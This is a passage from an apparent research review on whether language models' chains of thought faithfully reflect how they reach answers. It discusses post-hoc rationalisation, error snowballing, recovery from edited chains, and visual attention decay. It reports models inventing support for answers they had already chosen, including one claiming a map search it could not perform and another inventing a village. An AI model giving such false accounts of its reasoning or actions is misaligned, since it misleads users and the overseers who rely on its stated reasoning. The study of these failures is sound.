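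ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where ΔR is the change in reasoning ability, ΔF is the change in factual reliability, and the two δs are the smallest changes worth counting. The comparison also had to hold everything else fixed. A study of reasoning effort, for example, had to use the same model, questions and graders throughout. They examined 34 sources from their own collection and 24 from further searches. None met the criterion, even when they dropped the requirements for preset thresholds and reported uncertainty.

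This undercuts the claim that researchers have shown that reasoning reduces factual reliability. It doesn't prove that reasoning does no harm, because most of these studies could not have met the criterion even if reasoning were harmful. Some compared whole systems that differed in several ways. Others counted tokens without measuring reasoning ability separately, or measured something other than factual reliability. Yu and colleagues say the trade-off remains unresolved. They counted sources rather than independent experiments and did not try to cover the whole field.

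The criterion also leaves out some harms. It requires reasoning ability to rise, so it would not count a longer chain that made a model worse at placing towns and no better at anything else. Averages can also hide losses. One of the comparisons, of Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, found an overall gain even though some right answers became wrong.

Settling the dispute requires counting changes in both directions, and that comparison comes closest to doing so. Yu and colleagues propose going further with an experiment that starts every run from the same partial chain, varies how much checking the model does and when it stops, and counts both corrections and new unsupported claims. Applied to news stories about same-named towns, this experiment could estimate e and r directly and test whether r falls the longer a wrong town stays in the chain.

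## The view that the answer comes first and the steps justify it

The rates at which a chain adds and repairs errors matter only if the chain leads to the answer. On the fourth view, it often doesn't. The model settles on London as soon as it reads "Enfield", and the sentences about libraries and bus routes only make that choice look reasoned. Such a chain can't drift from the evidence to a wrong answer, because it never led to the answer. Correcting one of its steps would do no good, and a longer chain would only contain more reasons for London. In its pure form, the view says that

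P(answer | prompt, chain) = P(answer | prompt)

so swapping one chain for another would leave the answer's probability unchanged.

Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines it as reasoning that a model generates after its conclusion is fixed, and points out that a chain of reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

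An experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows a model working backwards in this way. In two small Gemma 2 models, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity that predicted, before the chain began, whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". They then strengthened the "yes" direction, using the same technique that made Gemma models refuse questions about famous players. In one example about sport, the unaltered model gave a true premise and the correct answer. With the "yes" direction strengthened, it changed its answer and supported it with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Steering the model towards an answer produced the false premise, which is the reverse of snowballing. But the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering may have affected the chain and the answer separately. The example also doesn't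 show how often models do this without steering.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports something similar for two small reasoning models that could use outside tools. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes (simple classifiers trained on its internal activity) predicted whether it would call a tool. Altering that activity changed some decisions. If the same holds for place names, a model may have decided not to look up "Enfield" before it writes any reasoning about whether it needs to.

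### How experts and models explain a location

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain where a photograph was taken. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. All three wrote chains for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical step names a visible feature and the places where it occurs, such as a type of roadside post common to Austria and the former Yugoslavia.

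Nine vision-language models then located the same scenes and explained their answers. A language model acting as judge compared each explanation with an expert's chain. It gave every point a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched evidence in the other text:

precision = average score of the model's points against the expert's chain

recall = average score of the expert's points against the model's chain

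F1 combines precision and recall for each scene, as in the place-name tests. Precision falls when a model cites things the expert did not use, and recall falls when it misses things the expert did use.

| Author of the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 55 | 65 | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 48 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 44 | 43 | 91% |
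| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 44 | 43 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 38 | 40 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24 | 48 | 29 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 36 | 25 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22 | 37 | 24 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27 | 25 | 22 | 64% |
| Control: given the location, no image | 28 | 20 | 18 | – |

The experts scored only 57 against one another because a scene usually contains more clues than anyone needs, and each expert picks different ones. A paraphrase of an expert's chain scored 98, and an expert's chain for a different scene scored 2.

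As a control, Talreja and colleagues told a language model the country and city and had it write an explanation without the image. Three of the four open models scored only 4 to 7 points higher than this control, and all four had lower precision. So these models' explanations matched the experts' evidence little better than text based on the name of the place. However, the control always had the right country, while the open models got it wrong in 31–42% of scenes. Giving the control each model's own guess would have made the comparison fairer.

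The larger models clearly took more from the pictures. But GPT-4.1's explanations scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though GPT-4.1 named the wrong country in 22% of scenes and Gemini in only 9%. The explanations may have had little to do with the choice of country. The scoring method could also account for the similar scores, because it rewards shared evidence, so a model that describes a roadside post correctly can score well even if it assigns the post to the wrong country.

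Talreja and colleagues read the low-scoring explanations and found that models chose a place first and then cited features to support it, whereas the experts considered several places for each feature and narrowed them down. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a white roadside post the German standard when the road was in Czechia. It identified a factory in an Indian landscape as a particular plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. For a scene in Ukraine, it got the country right but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no tools. Gemma 3 placed one picture in North Dakota and cited the power lines as common in rural North America. When the researchers shrank the picture, it chose Kharkiv, Ukraine, and again cited the power lines.

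Talreja and colleagues don't give a count of how often models jumped to a place. The instructions may explain part of the contrast. Models had to guess the location and identify the evidence behind the guess, whereas experts had instructions to follow their actual thinking and put the conclusion last. The benchmark also describes a good chain as one that moves from broad regions to specific ones. An expert who recognised Panama at a glance might still have written the steps in that order. Models may also have done reasoning that their visible explanations don't show. GPT-5 and the Gemini models can reason before writing an explanation, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish their models' raw chains.

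### Nearly the same reasons for opposite answers

If a chain of reasoning leads to an answer, it should usually change when the answer does. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* with 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. The test covered six models, two of them with thinking both on and off, for eight settings in total.

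The comparison uses two versions of the questions about obscure subjects. In one, the user presents the document as a source that contradicts the model's earlier answer. In the other, the model is told to answer from its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. In both, the model must give its reasoning first, then a confidence rating, then its answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other.

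Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says", then used software to turn each piece of reasoning into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of two vectors a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which equals one when they point in the same direction. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, barely below the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Reasoning about two unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

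In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times it wrote that he is a Japanese amateur astronomer and guitar teacher, known for Comet Ikeya-Seki. In one version it then partly accepted the document's claim, suggesting that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, while in the other it rejected the claim.

Llama 4 Maverick invented a second place with the same name as a real one. It was given a question about The Hague, along with a document that gave the answer as Douglas County. Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. The invented village would make the false document true without contradicting anything the model had learned about the Dutch city.

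Some answers adopted the document's claim but presented it as the model's own knowledge. An automatic search for such cases flagged 15.2% of Llama's 363 answers that followed the document, and 4–6% for the other settings. About 40% of the flags were false alarms, so Llama's real rate is probably near 9%. The village in Nebraska fits the view that a model accepts an answer and then invents support for it. It fits snowballing equally well, because Llama may have invented the village first and then accepted Douglas County because of it.

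The similarity scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Each setting has only 3 to 13 of the 71 pairs. The measure mostly captures a text's topic, so two accounts of the same astronomer will score as similar even if they reach different conclusions. Removing the phrases about sources also removes some of the wording most likely to differ. Most importantly, the two versions contained different instructions about whether to trust the document, so the same facts could reasonably lead to different answers.

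GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, its reasoning contained specific facts in one version and an admission of ignorance in the other. In the three settings that reveal a model's private thinking, that thinking was less similar between opposite answers (0.709) than the reasoning shown to the user was (0.787), mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The argument a user sees may therefore be more uniform than the private thinking behind it.

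### Different reasons for the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which the argument changes and the answer stays the same. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the two hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

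The full test had 4,834 such pairs of questions, about places, films, books and people. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, and the lean favoured the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.17%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% with a small thinking budget to 0.25% with the largest one, partly because it declined to answer less often and made up reasons instead.

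Arguments about continents don't explain all of this. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested 2,650 pairs of places with nearly the same longitude for questions about latitude, and nearly the same latitude for questions about longitude. GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06%, though the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o fell to zero.

Alternatively, the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts then lead to the answer. This could explain many of the cases, since in the typical model about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activity before it began to reason. The best probe predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to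 different types of question. They chose it from probes at many layers and positions, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

This is good evidence that something other than the stated argument influences the answer, but the influence is a bias towards the word "yes" or "no" rather than towards a particular town. Gemini also hadn't fixed its answer in advance, since it avoided the wrong "no" in 37% of its attempts at the second question.

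### When a model settles on an answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early the final answer becomes detectable in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tried three ways of predicting the answer from the first part of each chain: probing the model's internal activity, interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and having another model read the text so far.

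On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the interruptions were accurate almost from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text to identify the answer. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose along the chain, where zero means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged behind the probe somewhat even on hard questions.

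They also found that models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe detected a large shift in the answer. A "wait" in the text therefore often signals real uncertainty, although the evidence was mixed on whether the answer shifted at that point.

Recalling that Enfield is in London is like answering the MMLU questions, while working out which Enfield has a town manager and a newspaper from Greenwich nearby is more like answering the science questions. The view that the answer comes first may therefore hold only for a model that never notices there is more than one Enfield.

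Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined reasoning chains step by step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal state. They counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. Commitment and text matched on 61.9% of steps on average.

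Li and colleagues distinguish steps that change nothing from early commitment, where the internal reading locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. Early commitment made up only 1.4% of 168,302 detected mismatches. In 58.0%, the internal reading hardly moved while the model went on writing. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps", but the label refers only to their lack of effect on the reading, and the steps may be true and well supported. Cutting the chain at these steps, or replacing their text, also did less damage than doing the same elsewhere.

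The 58.0% is a share of mismatches, so it doesn't mean that models decided 58% of their answers early. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss the most important case for confabulated places, where a model commits immediately to the wrong Enfield and then argues for it at length.

### Chains that influence an answer without explaining it

One reply to this view is that its evidence comes from different kinds of text. An explanation that a user requests along with an answer need not contain the reasoning that produced the answer, while a chain that the model writes before answering could at least affect the answer.

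| Study | Text examined | Position relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Talreja and colleagues | Explanation requested together with the place | With the answer, often after it |
| Jeripity Venkata | Reasoning shown to the user, plus private thinking in three settings | Before |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning, from models with and without thinking | Before |
| Boppana and colleagues | Private reasoning, with internal readings | Before |
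| Li and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning, with internal readings | Before |

GeoRC is the only one of these studies that uses photographs, but it examines the kind of text least likely to have led to the answer. The two studies that track the answer inside the model do not ask the model to come up with a place.

Another reply is that a chain can affect the answer and still omit factors that influenced it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after they wrote a chain. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain had no effect, because a chain can go through alternatives and return to the first answer.

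Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In some of the imitation-trained models, confidence in that option rose during the chain, so the chain influenced the answer, but it never credited the hint. In the reasoning models, confidence was high from the start, so the chain had little influence even when it openly credited the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also distinguishes between influencing an answer and disclosing its causes, arguing that a chain can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered. For example, an answer about the Valencia flood could depend on the chain's remarks about European buildings even if the chain never mentioned the shirt.

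Models may also need the chain of thought to solve hard problems. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, writing one raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%, but made almost no difference in spotting anachronisms. The model can't have settled on all the extra correct answers before it began to write. The smaller model gained nothing on the puzzles, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a chain helps.

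Such gains don't prove that the content of the steps caused them, since filler text produced much of the benefit in the recall experiments with Gemini. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that the intermediate text may work like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed earlier critical studies as products of a quirk in now-obsolete models. The researchers interviewed, including the critics, accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Outsiders have little way to check, because the leading companies don't give the public the access needed to read a model's internal state.

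## Whether the final answer depends on the early step

Suppose a chain starts by wrongly placing the school in London, and an experimenter changes "London" to "Connecticut" and has the model continue. If early errors spread, this correction should change the answer. If the chain only justifies an answer the model has already chosen, the answer should still be London. The experimenter can also plant "London" in a chain that correctly began with Connecticut. If early errors spread, the planted error should reach the answer, but a model that repairs errors well should correct it.

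If the model answers correctly after an error is planted, it may have repaired the error or never used the step. The text after the edit helps distinguish these, since a repair should appear as a withdrawn claim or extra checking. A wrong answer after a correction is also ambiguous, because the model may have chosen London in advance, or the name "Enfield" may have led it back to London, as popularity bias predicts.

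| Edit | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Whether the step makes the answer more accurate | The model may work the step out again |
| Reword or replace a step | Whether the wording matters apart from the content | Rewording can remove useful signs of doubt |
| Plant an error | How often the model recovers from a false step | The error may be unlike those the model makes itself |
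| Correct an error | Whether that error kept the answer wrong | Other errors or missing knowledge can also keep it wrong |
| Change the evidence but keep the chain | Whether the answer follows the chain or the evidence | Evidence seldom changes halfway through an ordinary chat |

### How often models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models had already solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits. Some edits were harmless, such as rewording, while others inserted noise, a faulty step or a false mathematical "fact". The model then continued the chain eight times, and passed if at least five of the eight answers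 were right.

Other researchers planted more than one step. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the chain with a summary of a correct solution, with the result changed by 1 or 10. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of chains in which the same model had gone wrong. All three studies used mathematics problems that the models did not always solve. R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1.

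| What the experimenters put in the chain | Model | For comparison | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, 30% of the way through | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | All problems solved beforehand | 65% |
| The same | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All problems solved beforehand | 94% |
| The same | QwQ-32B | All problems solved beforehand | 99% |
| A solution with a false result | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95% with the true result | 29% |
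| The same | Qwen3-8B | 71% with the true result | 37% |
| First 30% of a failed chain | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50% from scratch | 38% |
| First 15% of a failed chain | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Accuracy from scratch | 20 points lower |

The two largest drops in accuracy came from inserting a finished solution. Liao and colleagues changed the answer itself, though they call the change minor. Their comparison also overstates the harm, because the version with the true result gives the model most of the solution. On a separate benchmark they built from flawed first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4% in eight models.

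A single edit among correct steps did much less damage. QwQ-32B passed 97% of the problems when it took over chains that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model passed only 67% when it took over QwQ's chains. The model that continued the chain therefore mattered far more than the one that started it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the opening decides the outcome. The strongest models also stayed above 99% after as many as five faulty steps when they could reason between them.

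The chains that von Recum and colleagues examined contain signs of repair. Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Models often wrote "wait" and returned to the problem, so they had not simply ignored the planted text. But they also expressed doubt after some correct steps that another model had written, so some of the doubt may be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

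Rewording the chain had the opposite effect. It cut expressions of doubt by about half and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though the content stayed the same. This suggests that doubt helps models recover. In several models, however, early rewording also made the chains about 60% shorter, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from reasoning less.

These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be for an obscure town. The models could already solve every problem, and they kept their own correct steps from before the edit. A model that barely knows Enfield, Connecticut, and starts by choosing the Enfield in London has neither advantage.

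### Where the error falls

In the test by von Recum and colleagues, earlier edits did more harm. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they kept more of a failed chain. The two results are consistent, because a single edit made later has more correct steps before it, while a longer opening from a failed chain usually contains more wrong steps.

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make on their own. In 89% of 484 failed chains from four models, they found an early wrong commitment that later reflection never fixed. Of these errors, 44% occurred in the first fifth of the chain. The sample left out every chain that recovered, so the 89% can't be used to estimate how often models recover from such errors.

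The researchers then deleted the text from the error onwards and had the models try again. gpt-oss-20b reached the right answer in 17.5% of these attempts, compared with 6.7% when it kept the error and restarted from a later attempt to check its work. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 13.9% and 9.5%. Removing the error helped, as the snowballing view predicts, but more than 80% of the new attempts still failed. Some cuts may have missed the real error, because a small model predicted where it was. If the cuts did remove the error, most of these problems were too hard for the models even without it.

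Training can make a model depend less on its opening, whether that opening is good or bad. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained their small model to continue from its own failed openings, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. This raised its accuracy from 38% to 47% when it started from the first 30% of a failed chain, but lowered it from 70% to 66% when it started from the first 30% of a successful one. Training therefore seems to have raised both rates in the repair formula, the chance of repairing an error and the chance of introducing one.

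### Openings that answer a different question

A chain of reasoning about the wrong Enfield may contain no false statements about that town, but it answers a different question from the one asked. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested something similar with science, coding and mathematics problems in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). One problem asked for the value of a polynomial at 8, but the opening planted in the model's reasoning calculated the value of a similar polynomial at 6. Other planted openings were empty rambling, solutions to unrelated problems, or flawed solutions to the right problem.

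In tests of five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most could tell when asked directly that an opening was rambling or addressed a different problem, though they were poor at spotting flawed solutions. When the same text began their own chain of reasoning, they often carried on with it. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% from its original level. Larger models did not do better with short, irrelevant openings, where the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

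Adding "But wait, let me think again" after flawed solutions and complete solutions to a similar problem raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to at most about half its normal level. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failed chains, all of which began with a short irrelevant opening. In 29, the model reconsidered something, but only within the wrong problem. A model that has confused two Enfields could similarly check which London borough Enfield belongs to without checking whether the article is about London.

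These models recovered much less often than those von Recum and colleagues tested, although many belong to the same family. The type of edit probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues replaced the whole opening, often with text that already ended in an answer, so the chain contained no correct steps for the model to return to.

### Corrections that a model accepts without changing its answer

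Planting errors shows whether they can spread, but not whether removing an error from a chain that went wrong on its own would have corrected the answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about internet standards, whose official documents give a definite answer. The wording of one set of questions was entirely true, while each question in another set contained three false facts. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question five times.

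The audit split each chain into claims. A language model, under human supervision, marked the false ones and recorded whether the audited model later accepted, corrected or rejected them. The audit also counted how often the most important false claims recurred and how often the audited model reflected on its reasoning.

On the truthfully worded questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, its chains contained about seven false claims on average. The model corrected 42% of these claims and rejected another 13%, but still answered incorrectly. For example, when asked which standard RFC 3866 had replaced, it wrongly described RFC 3866 as a document about email headers, expressed doubt several times, and then cited a web page it had not looked up. It wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

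Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors, because wrong chains contained an average of 9.3 reflections and right ones 4.4. But the wrong chains also contained 43% more claims, so the difference per claim is smaller. The wrong answers also came from requests for specific facts, such as dates, while the right ones came from open "why" questions. A model may reflect more because it can't recall a date, without the reflection causing the error. The important false claims recurred 1.4 times in the wrong chains and 1.3 times in the right ones, though the figure for wrong chains rose to 2.1 when the question itself contained false facts.

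For the editing test, Lu and colleagues chose 40 chains with false claims. They inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim, deleted everything that followed, and had a model continue the chain. The model accepted 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits removed the errors from the final answer. If both figures cover the same edits, an accepted correction led to an error-free answer at most 31% of the time. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

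The edit deleted the rest of the chain, so old steps built on the false claim can't explain the failures. When the correction came before the first false claim, the chain contained no false claims, so the model must have produced new ones. Sometimes it did so after rejecting the correction. Other times it accepted the correction, dropped one false claim and kept another. Lu and colleagues add that the inserted fact was not part of the model's own knowledge, so the model had little to connect it to, and that false wording in a question continued to bias the answer towards that wording.

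The answer also did not always follow from the chain. After the edits, the chain supported the answer in 80% of cases with truthful questions but only 48% of cases where the question contained false facts. Compared with most of the evidence in this audit, this result better fits the view that the answer comes before the chain.

The success rate may be low partly because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains but a much smaller model, an R1-Distill with 14 billion parameters, continued them. The swaps with QwQ-32B showed that a weaker model can fail even after a good start. The standard was also strict, because an answer with any factual error counted as a failure even if the correction had fixed the original error.

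In a parallel test, Lu and colleagues inserted false facts into 30 correct chains. In some chains, the false fact carried through to the answer. In others, the model rejected it at once or used it for a few steps before dropping it. The same kind of edit can therefore lead to either snowballing or repair, depending on the chain.

### When the chain and the evidence disagree

In the Enfield and Valencia examples, the chain contains a false conclusion while the true evidence remains available. Li, Shi and Li (2026) created this conflict deliberately in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They took questions from MuSiQue and a similar dataset, HotpotQA, with the passages needed to answer them, and made a second version of the passages that supported a different answer. One edit changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote a chain from one version, and the researchers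 then supplied the other version and asked for the answer.

The researchers produced the answer in two ways. In "continuation", the new evidence came first, the stored chain followed in the model's own thinking section, and the model answered immediately. In a "separate call", a new request gave the model the question, the chain and then the evidence, with thinking switched off. They also tried a separate call with the evidence before the chain. The table shows how often the answer followed the evidence on HotpotQA.

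| Model | Continuation (chain last) | Separate call, chain last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 14% | 38% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 29% | 60% |

On MuSiQue, the answer followed the evidence in 10–12% of cases with continuation and in 41–62% with a separate call that put the evidence last. Most of the other answers repeated the chain's conclusion. Larger models followed the evidence only slightly more often. Among the Qwen3 models on HotpotQA, the rate with continuation rose from 9% at 4 billion parameters to 21% at 32 billion.

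For Gemma and Qwen, the order of the chain and the evidence accounted for most of the difference. For gpt-oss-20b, putting the chain in the model's own thinking section, along with the instruction that came with it, mattered more than the order. The experiment doesn't explain why order matters. Models may give more weight to recent text, or treat whatever comes last as an update, which would often be sensible.

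In ordinary reasoning, the chain comes between the article or photograph and the answer, which is the less favourable order. The claim "this is Enfield in London" is then closer to the answer than the article that refutes it. Repeating the article after the chain might therefore help, at least in models like Gemma and Qwen.

Telling Qwen3-14B to check its chain against the evidence did not help. In tests by Li, Shi and Li, the model followed the evidence in 13% of cases with this instruction, about the same as before. It wrote almost no additional text, so it had little room to check anything. When it reasoned afresh from the evidence, with the old chain presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 87% of cases and wrote about twice as much text.

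The study also shows that deleting a chain is a poor test of whether a model defers to it, because a chain can help a model just as much when the model is prepared to overrule it. With only the relevant passages supplied, removing a correct chain lowered accuracy by similar amounts in continuation and in the separate call, with differences of at most 4.7 percentage points. Yet the two methods resolved conflicts very differently.

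### Which prediction holds for which task

Repair is the best-supported prediction when the model can solve the problem anyway, the chain has one false step among correct ones, and the model has room to continue. Snowballing is better supported when the chain already contains a wrong conclusion, especially if the model has to answer without further reasoning. The answer depends mostly on the end of the chain. In two Qwen3 models, Li, Shi and Li found that the last line alone gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole chain. An early choice of London would then matter mainly if it still appeared in that line.

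The conflict test contradicts the pure version of the view that the answer comes first. When the evidence was true and the chain contained an invented answer, the three models still followed the chain in 62–71% of HotpotQA cases under continuation, so their answers can't have been independent of it. For facts that a model can't recall, the audit doesn't clearly support any of the views, because an answer that stays wrong after a correction may only mean that the model doesn't know the right one.

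None of these experiments used places with the same name. The conflict test includes a birthplace, but it swaps in a different name, so the chain and the evidence visibly disagree. With Enfield, both contain the same word, and the model can detect the conflict only by comparing the county, the newspaper or some other detail. Models may therefore miss this kind of conflict more often than the kind tested.

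## Whether reasoning about a photograph keeps returning to the photograph

In the conflict tests, the evidence and the chain of reasoning were both text. With a photograph, the model first has to put the evidence into words, and its description may leave out an important detail. A model that writes "flooded street, Venice Beach shirt" can reason from that phrase for a page without using the number plate in the photograph.

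A vision-language model cuts a picture into a grid of small patches and converts each patch into the same format as a word token. It then processes these image tokens, the question and its own earlier output as one sequence. A picture usually becomes hundreds or thousands of image tokens, and a number plate may account for only a few of them.

The model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each layer, several attention heads give every earlier token i a score sᵢ, which depends on the token the model is processing, and convert the scores into weights:

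aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The attention weights add up to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the picture. Suppose a picture takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 100, and every token gets the same score. The picture receives 87% of the attention after 50 tokens of reasoning and 32% after 2,000. Real models score tokens unequally, but the picture's share will still shrink unless its scores rise as the chain grows.

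*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured the share of attention that eight open models gave to the image while working on problems involving mathematics, logic and visual illusions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose. The decline also appeared when they counted only the attention head most focused on the image at each step.

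A model can still use information from a picture when its attention to the image is low. Once it has written "stucco walls", later tokens can get that information from the words. Sammani and Deligiannis therefore deleted all the image tokens partway through the answer. This removed up to 59% of the prompt with only a very small drop in accuracy. Perhaps the models had already taken in everything they needed, but accuracy also wouldn't drop if a model never went back to check the picture. Testing with a photograph whose decisive clue is missing from the model's first description would help to distinguish these explanations.

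### Longer chains and weaker attention

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, argued that fading attention to the image makes reasoning models hallucinate more. They compared eight reasoning models of 3 or 7 billion parameters with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were based on. Every reasoning model did worse overall across five tests of perception, and the reasoning models gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions.

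The researchers then varied the length of the chains by strengthening or weakening an internal direction that separates long chains from short ones. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the chains grew, and it peaked at longer lengths for mathematics problems than for perception problems.

However, leaving the chain empty also made the same models worse at perception. If the chain itself did the damage, removing it should have helped. Some of the gap with the original models may therefore come from the training, which can change how a model handles pictures regardless of the chain's length. The models also wrote at most about 300 tokens of thinking on the perception tasks, so the results may not carry over to models that write thousands.

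*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later compared similar models and found more mixed results on two tests that Liu and colleagues had also used. Six existing reasoning models all scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail, but three of them beat it on MMHalu, a test of invented content.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning models attend less to images than their base models do. It also reports that chains without hallucinations almost always lead to answers without them, although both could result from the picture being easy. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) instead identifies "divergent thinking" as a key cause.

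### "Let me check" without another look

Qian, Ma and colleagues looked for the moments when a chain leaves the picture behind. They measured the model's uncertainty at each step by its entropy:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more continuations become plausible. They counted a step as uncertain if H was above 1.0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69 and three give 1.10.

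On questions about everyday scenes and mathematics, the uncertain steps clustered at connecting words such as "however" and "therefore". More than 70% of errors began immediately after such a step. The error rate was three times as high around connecting words as in plain description.

But entropy also measures uncertainty about wording. A model may be sure what the picture contains and still be unsure whether to begin a sentence with "however", "but" or "still". Connecting words also tend to introduce conclusions, which are easier to get wrong than descriptions, so entropy can help locate errors without causing them.

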